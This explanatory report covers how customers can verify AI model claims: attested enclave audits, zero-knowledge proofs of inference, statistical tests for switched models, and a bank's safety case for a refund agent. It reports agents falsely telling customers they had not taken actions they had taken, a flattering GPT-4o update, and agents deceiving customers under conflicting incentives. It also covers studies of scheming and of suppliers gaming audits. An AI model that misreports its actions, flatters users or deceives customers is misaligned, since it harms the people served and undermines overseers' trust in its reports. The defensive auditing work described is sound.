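In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other use an enclave to test a model:

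1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a description of both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted questions and marking program.
3. The enclave decrypts the files, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, questions and marking program. The record goes into a public log.

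The group built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The prototype processed 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, about 48 times as much. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the paper's price for ordinary processors without an enclave.

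If each of the 500 refund questions takes 300 tokens, the enclave would need about 23 hours and $9. That is affordable for a test but too slow for answering customers. The compressed model got 51% of general knowledge questions right, compared with 59% for the full version, so its score is a poor substitute for the full model's. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the cost overhead to about five times.

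Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have broken some enclaves. Running the test on several makers' chips makes a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one of those chips could leak the model. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the attacks its H100 chip is meant to protect against.

A genuine attestation with a valid signature can also describe unsafe software. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of commercial services that run models in attested hardware, gave RedPill's Phala models a low rating in May 2026 because their software let the operator log in remotely. It rated NEAR AI higher, partly because NEAR AI publicly records changes to its software.

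Most customers have only logs to rely on, which noze considers the level of proof available in production today. Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to many companies' models, doesn't log requests and replies unless the customer turns logging on. A retailer that uses Bedrock for a refund agent should turn it on before the agent goes live.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the confidential information behind it. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to a specific model, runs the test, and produces a proof that this model got the stated score. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model or trusting a chip maker.

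These proofs are possible because checking arithmetic can take much less computation than doing it. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, *A* and *B*, in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer *C*, the auditor picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 50 million multiplications. The two always match if *C* is right. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong *C* passes the check at most about once in two billion tries. Real systems use more elaborate checks and add random values to hide the model.

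*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test score. The auditor chooses how to score the model and what counts as a pass, then the developer commits to its model before the auditor reveals the questions. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These timings cover the main operations, not a complete test. At 131 seconds each, 500 questions would take about 18 hours.

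Other researchers have produced proofs for individual replies from much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system that produces proofs for whole replies.

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Cost | Hides the model? |
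|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | A test score, with timings for the main operations only | 131 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A whole reply | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | One token by default | 70 to 95 times normal running | Yes |

The FlashProve overhead figure comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That row is for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which appears to be the largest model anyone has handled so far. The table omits Anthropic's Claude models because the published measurements don't cover them.

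A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving 500 refund conversations of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one graphics chip. Proving all 10,000 of the retailer's monthly requests would cost $640, compared with the $5,000 a month it pays for its model. But after about 19,000 proofs, an outsider could reconstruct the model, so Sable suits models that are already public.

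Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at only 86% of positions, although its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by less than a point. The provider has to serve the whole-number version to customers, or its proofs will apply to a model they don't use.

Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes between likely words, and that it would accept a reply the provider had cut short. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. Solberg has a rival system to promote, but others can confirm these specific limits because Anthropic has released the code. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the phrase "intermediate progress", which seems about right. Gong, Liu and Li (2026),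 in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, add that a valid proof ties a reply to the model the provider committed to, but doesn't show that the provider did as much computing as the model's advertised size suggests.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run of this kind on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If a model has 80 layers and the auditor checks eight at random, cheating confined to one layer would go undetected nine times out of ten. Repeated checks would make detection more likely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another method, which takes milliseconds on a model for which an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds. However, each proof reveals some of the model's parameters.

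### Has the supplier switched the model?

A customer without a proof or an attestation can compare the service's replies with those of a reference copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of samples come from the same source.

The customer sends the same prompts several times to the service and to the reference copy, and measures how much the two sets of replies differ. It then mixes the replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference again. Suppose it does this 1,000 times, and only ten random splits differ at least as much as the original two sets. A gap that large would then arise about 1% of the time if both models were the same. The researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of the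 models Meta had published.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. At one of them, replies sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples compared.

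With a public model, the retailer can run its own reference copy. If it buys a closed model through a reseller, it can use the developer's service as the reference. If it buys directly from the developer, it can save a few thousand replies when it first tests the agent and compare later replies with them. This would reveal a change, but not whether the new replies are worse.

Honest suppliers can also fail these tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists ordinary settings that alter replies, such as hidden instructions and how much randomness the service allows. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a test flagged 78% of switched models and only 8% of small changes in randomness, but also 61% of changes in how much the model reasoned.

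Even an 8% false-alarm rate matters if cheating is rare. Imagine 1,000 suppliers, of which 50 switch models and 950 have only slightly changed the randomness of their model's output. The test would flag 39 of the 50 and 76 of the 950, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. A retailer should ask questions before accusing a flagged supplier.

Suppliers may also switch models for only a small share of requests. If a supplier did this 5% of the time, about ten of 200 test replies would come from the wrong model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate that share, using 16 models from 10 families. A supplier that recognises the test prompts could still use the right model to answer them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites this as a known way to escape detection, so the retailer should mix its test prompts with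 real refund requests.

Tests work much better if the supplier shares traces of the model's internal calculations. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a method that detects heavy compression of a model almost perfectly from two tokens. This approach would suit an auditor more than a retailer, because someone has to repeat the calculations on the original model to compare the traces.

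### A refund score that a customer can check

Commitments and protected hardware can be combined to produce a score that the retailer can check for itself:

1. On June 1 an auditor publishes the hash of a file containing 500 new refund questions, a marking program, a pass mark of 95% and a long random number. The developer doesn't see the file.
2. On June 2 the developer publishes the hash of its model.
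3. On June 3 both check the enclave's attestation and upload their encrypted files.
4. The enclave confirms that the files match the published hashes and runs the test. The model gets 480 questions right, and the chip signs the record.
5. The retailer downloads the record and checks each line.

| Line in the record | What the retailer compares it with | What a mismatch would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the test | The auditor's code from June 1 | Someone changed the questions, marking or pass mark |
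| Hash of the model | The developer's code from June 2 | The developer tested a different model |
| Description of the software | The published enclave software | Other software ran, which might have faked the score or leaked the files |
| Signature | The chip maker's public key | Someone forged or altered the record |
| Score of 480 out of 500 | The 96% in the developer's brochure | The brochure is wrong |

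A small program could do all this in seconds, and the retailer would never see the questions or the model.

The order of the steps matters because a developer who knows the test questions in advance can train a model to pass them and fail elsewhere, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026). One of their models got a valid certificate for more than 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new questions of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They recommend fresh questions that are independent of the model and its training data, so the auditor can't keep reusing the same 500 questions once the developer has learned much about them.

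The signed record covers one model on one day. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer can also serve customers from an enclave, with an attestation linking each reply to the tested model. Without these attestations, the retailer has to rely on statistical tests to check whether replies come from that model. A matching model hash wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's faults of August 2025, because they arose in the systems around the models.

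### Poor tests and missing results

All these checks can succeed even if the test measures the wrong thing, for example by leaving out customers who changed their minds. To look for such gaps, the retailer could choose some questions and ask the auditor to reveal them, provided the auditor had committed to each question separately.

A developer can also hide bad results. Suppose four auditors each write a 500-question test of the same kind, and the model's true accuracy is 94%. Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the best of the four will average about 95.1%. If the developer publishes only the best score, the retailer gets a genuine record, but the score is probably too high.

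*FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting which adverts people will click, uses a stricter procedure. Before looking at any test results, the researchers list every version of the model they will report and how they will interpret the outcome. Their software writes a receipt for each version before calculating its score and blocks the test from being run again. They then report every version on the list. They identify the files with MD5, an older hash function that lets people deliberately create two files with the same hash, so SHA-256 would be a better choice when the developer has a reason to cheat.

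An AI developer could publish such a list in advance, and the enclave could log the start of each test before anyone knew the score. A missing result would then be obvious. The log wouldn't include practice runs on similar questions outside the enclave, so an auditor would still need the developer's internal records to find them.

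## What evidence would justify a customer's trust

A customer needs more than a genuine test score before it can rely on an AI agent. A safety case combines the things it needs into a single argument. Developers have written long safety cases about severe risks, but a customer can write a short one about its own use of a model.

A hypothetical US bank handles 20,000 payment disputes a month, mostly from customers who don't recognise a charge. It is considering an AI agent that would talk to the customer, look up the transaction, and then refund up to $500, reject the dispute or pass it to staff. Its staff currently get about 3% of these decisions wrong.

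### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. The bank should also write down its assumptions.

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The bank's main claim is that the agent gets no more small disputes wrong than staff do, and can't cause a serious loss before someone stops it.
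- Evidence is a set of facts, such as test results, logs or an auditor's report.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the agent did well on a random sample of last year's disputes, so it should do well on similar ones this year.
- An assumption is something the argument takes for granted, such as this year's disputes being similar. If a new kind of scam appears, staff can look at the list and see which part of the argument no longer holds.

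Ideally, the developer would supply part of this evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem with an imaginary robot maker that wanted Google's Gemini 2.5 to write its code. They tried to build on Google DeepMind's published case that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who use it.

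That case was of little use to a customer. It applied to use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also covered only severe harm, which the team defined as more than $1 billion, while the robot maker's limit was $10 million. And it had unresolved weaknesses, some of which Google DeepMind's researchers had pointed out. In other safety-critical industries, suppliers state the conditions under which a component is safe and the ways it can fail. Barrett and colleagues say AI developers should do the same but currently don't, so the bank has to write its own case.

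### Six claims about the agent

The bank's main claim depends on six narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who can see it | Form in which the bank could receive it | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is accurate on this work | Its decisions on a random sample of the bank's past disputes | The bank | Its own test results | Future disputes will resemble past ones |
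| The tested version is the one served | A signed record linking each reply to the tested model, filters and software | The developer and an auditor | A signature that the bank's software can check | The hardware and software behind the signature |
| The developer announces changes | Its full log of changes, compared with the notices it sent | The developer and an auditor | Each notice, plus an auditor's count of unannounced changes | The log is complete |
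| Safeguards resist manipulation | Skilled attacks on the bank's own set-up | The bank, the developer and the testers | The number of attacks tried and the number that worked, by type | Nobody will invent a better attack |
| The developer followed its own release rules | Dated pass marks, all test runs, and records of who approved the release | The developer's staff and board, and an auditor | An auditor's conclusion that lists any breaches | The auditor's judgement, and the quality of the rules |
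| The developer reports incidents | Its internal incident log, compared with its reports | The developer and an auditor, and regulators in part | Prompt notice of anything affecting the bank, plus an auditor's comparison | The developer noticed the incidents |

The bank can check accuracy by itself and can partly check for manipulation. To check the other four claims, it needs an auditor or the developer's records. For instance, if it can't get signed replies, it has to compare replies statistically. *API-TAIL* looks for individual replies that stand out, because honest changes in settings tend to shift all replies together, while an occasional switch to a cheaper model affects only some of them.

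Relying on all six claims is risky. If the bank were 90% sure of each one, and the claims were independent, it could be only 53% sure that all of them were true (0.9⁶). They probably aren't independent, since a developer that is careful about announcing changes is likely to be careful about reporting incidents. Even so, the bank should try to design the system so that one false claim doesn't ruin the argument. For example, ordinary software could stop the agent from refunding more than a total of $50,000 a day. This would limit the bank's daily loss from bad refunds even if somebody learned to manipulate the agent, although it wouldn't help customers whose valid disputes the agent rejected.

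Changes to the model need a similar precaution. In the robot maker's safety case, a new version of the model was not allowed to add code until the company had assessed it again. The bank could let an updated agent draft decisions, but not make them, until it had passed the bank's tests, though the bank would have to know about the update to do this.

Incidents are urgent because the agent works quickly. Banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The agent would handle about 1,000 disputes in that time, and about 10,000 in the 15 days that California gives developers to report most incidents. The bank therefore needs a contract that requires notice of incidents within hours.

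Much of the evidence in the table doesn't need to be secret:

- **Shared in full:** the model's version number, notices of changes, the pass mark and the date the developer set it, the size and score of each relevant test, and all records of the bank's own agent.
- **Shared in summary:** how often attacks succeed, incidents that affected other customers, and error rates on other customers' work.
- **Shown only to an auditor:** attacks that still work, test questions in use, staff discussions about a release, and logs that reveal other customers' data or the developer's training methods.

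If an attack works on the bank's own agent, though, the bank's security staff may need to see it right away.

### What the bank can test itself

The bank should test the agent on the bank's past disputes, with the instructions, tools and rules the agent will use in practice. Those instructions, tools and rules can affect the results as much as the choice of model.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four models in a simulated bank, each in five different set-ups. One model handled 94% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but only 82% when it had to find the bank's rules with a search tool, dropping it from first to last among the four. Huyut used mid-sized open models with reasoning switched off, and the strongest models may cope better. But a developer's test of its model in one set-up is still weak evidence of how well the model will do in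 a bank's own set-up.

Dates caused many of the errors. In the simulated bank, customers had 13 months to claim a refund for an unauthorised payment, and the models sometimes refunded older claims or failed to pass them to a supervisor. In a basic set-up, the models handled 69% of unauthorised-payment cases correctly, compared with 88% when a second copy reviewed their actions. The bank should therefore test disputes just inside and just outside each deadline, and should probably have ordinary software work out the dates.

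Staff who mark the results need to check what the agent did as well as what it said. In 26% of the rule violations that Huyut found, the agent told the customer it hadn't taken an action that it had just taken. Anyone who read only the conversation would have marked it as a correct refusal.

An agent can also reach the right decision in the wrong way. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank that wants a customer to confirm a spoken complaint in writing must say so at the time and give an address. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents met requirements like this. In 140 banking runs, seven models got the right outcome 132 times, but also followed the required process in only 8 of those. An AI judge did some of the marking, and it disagreed with a human expert on about 12% of the cases used to develop it, so the exact number is uncertain. The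 newest models might do better.

Results like these make it hard to interpret a developer's claim that its agent is "98% accurate in banking". DeepSeek's V4 Flash model got between 85% and 93% of Huyut's cases right, depending on the set-up. In *CXBench*, which also covers five other industries, the same model got both the outcome and the process right in only 13% of runs. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) made agents find the relevant rules among about 700 bank documents, and the best models then available succeeded only about a quarter of the time. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that supplying the right documents raised the success rate to only about 40%. The bank can't compare its own results with the developer's figure until it knows what sort of test produced that figure.

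The bank should also have its staff try to cheat the agent. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tests service agents against customers who manipulate them for profit. The paper's instructions for a bank's agent include protecting the bank's profitability and resolving issues fairly. These goals can conflict, and an agent that puts profit first may reject a valid dispute. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes test cases for this problem, including 64 in which the company owes the customer something and 48 in which it is right to refuse. The bank needs both kinds, because an agent that refunded everybody would get a perfect score if it were tested only on valid disputes.

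### Nine errors in 200 disputes

Suppose the developer states that the agent gets 2% of disputes wrong. The bank tests it on 200 of its own disputes, chosen at random, and finds 9 errors instead of the expected 4. If the true error rate were 2%, the probability of at least 9 errors would be 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 0 to 8, which is about 0.02.

The developer's figure therefore probably doesn't apply to this bank, but the developer may still have reported it honestly. The agent might get 1% of recent claims wrong and 11% of old ones. If a tenth of the developer's test cases were old claims, its overall error rate would be 2%. If three tenths of the bank's disputes are old claims, the bank should expect 4%, or 8 errors in 200. Sorting the nine errors by type could reveal this pattern, and the bank could then send old claims to staff.

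The bank also has not shown that the agent is worse than its staff, who get 3% wrong. If the agent's true error rate were 3%, the bank would still find nine or more errors about 15 times in 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 8%, which is too wide for a decision. With 1,000 disputes, the margin of error would be a little over one percentage point either way.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

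A larger sample helps with common errors but much less with rare ones. If the agent reveals another customer's account details once in 10,000 disputes, the bank has a 2% chance of seeing this in 200 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. If staff spent ten minutes checking each result, that would take 5,000 hours. In live use, the agent would handle 30,000 disputes in six weeks and, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, leak about three customers' details.

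Barrett and colleagues included a target of 1 in 10,000 in the robot maker's main claim. One weakness they listed was that nobody had explained where the number came from or how confident the company could be of meeting it.

The bank also can't find every rare failure by testing the agent on past disputes, however many it uses. Those disputes were handled by staff, so they don't include a new trick that fools the agent or a server fault that garbles its decisions.

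Rare failures can also cost more than common ones. If each ordinary error costs $100, a 2% error rate costs the bank $40,000 a month. If the agent also exposes thousands of customers' accounts once in a million disputes, or about once every four years, at a cost of $5 million each time, that averages $100,000 a month. The bank would almost certainly never see that failure in a test.

Since the bank can't measure these failures, it has to limit the damage they could do. It could give the agent access only to the account of the customer it is talking to, and make the agent easy for staff to switch off. The OCC's framework for examiners suggests a similar approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and may consider whether it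 could reverse an agent's actions. For example, a bank can often correct a mistaken refund but can't take back leaked account details.

The developer may have better evidence about rare failures because it can observe many customers' agents. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would happen about 100 times in a million. The developer would still have to notice these cases and tell the bank about them, so the value of this evidence depends on the developer's monitoring and its record of reporting incidents.

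### Results, contracts and evidence about process

Some buyers may feel they need only good results, a contract, and someone to pay if things go wrong. A bank checks that its cash machines give out the right amount of money, and claims compensation if they don't. It doesn't usually ask how the manufacturer runs its meetings. Evidence about a developer's process is also hard to interpret, and a good process doesn't guarantee a good product. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before releasing it in April 2025, but the updated model still flattered people.

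For ordinary errors in small disputes, this view is mostly right. The errors happen often enough for the bank to count them, and the bank can afford to correct them. If there are too many, it can stop using the agent. A report on how the developer approved the model would add little to a test on 1,000 of the bank's own disputes.

Contracts protect customers less against large, rare losses. Standard terms have limited the developer's liability to roughly a year's fees, so a bank that pays $600,000 a year could recover at most about 12% of a $5 million loss. A higher limit would help, but the bank might still have to prove that the developer was at fault. It would then need evidence from the developer's records that it had previously decided it could do without.

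Test results also apply only to the version the bank tested. To judge whether next month's version will be as good, the bank needs to know how the developer tests updates and whether it releases them despite bad results. Even excellent figures from the bank's own tests can't show whether the developer announces every change or reports every incident.

Companies that deploy AI systems also have a legal reason to want evidence about process. Brundage and colleagues note that standards of care for deploying these systems are unsettled, so a court may later decide that a company was negligent. An independent audit could help the company show that it had taken reasonable care. They also argue that an audit of a business that builds on a model can be fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners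 now ask about AI suppliers and shutdown arrangements in every routine bank examination. Good test results alone wouldn't answer those questions.

The bank in this example could reasonably start by relying on results and a contract, provided that it tests a larger sample first, keeps the $500 limit and the daily cap, and has staff recheck some of the agent's decisions. Before letting the agent decide disputes worth $50,000, it should ask for an auditor's conclusions on the developer's releases and incident reports. If the developer refuses, the agent can still gather the documents for large disputes and leave the decision to staff. Barrett and colleagues reached a similar compromise. They couldn't justify letting the robot maker use the coding agent as first planned, so they considered instead whether the company should invest in better controls and gather more evidence.
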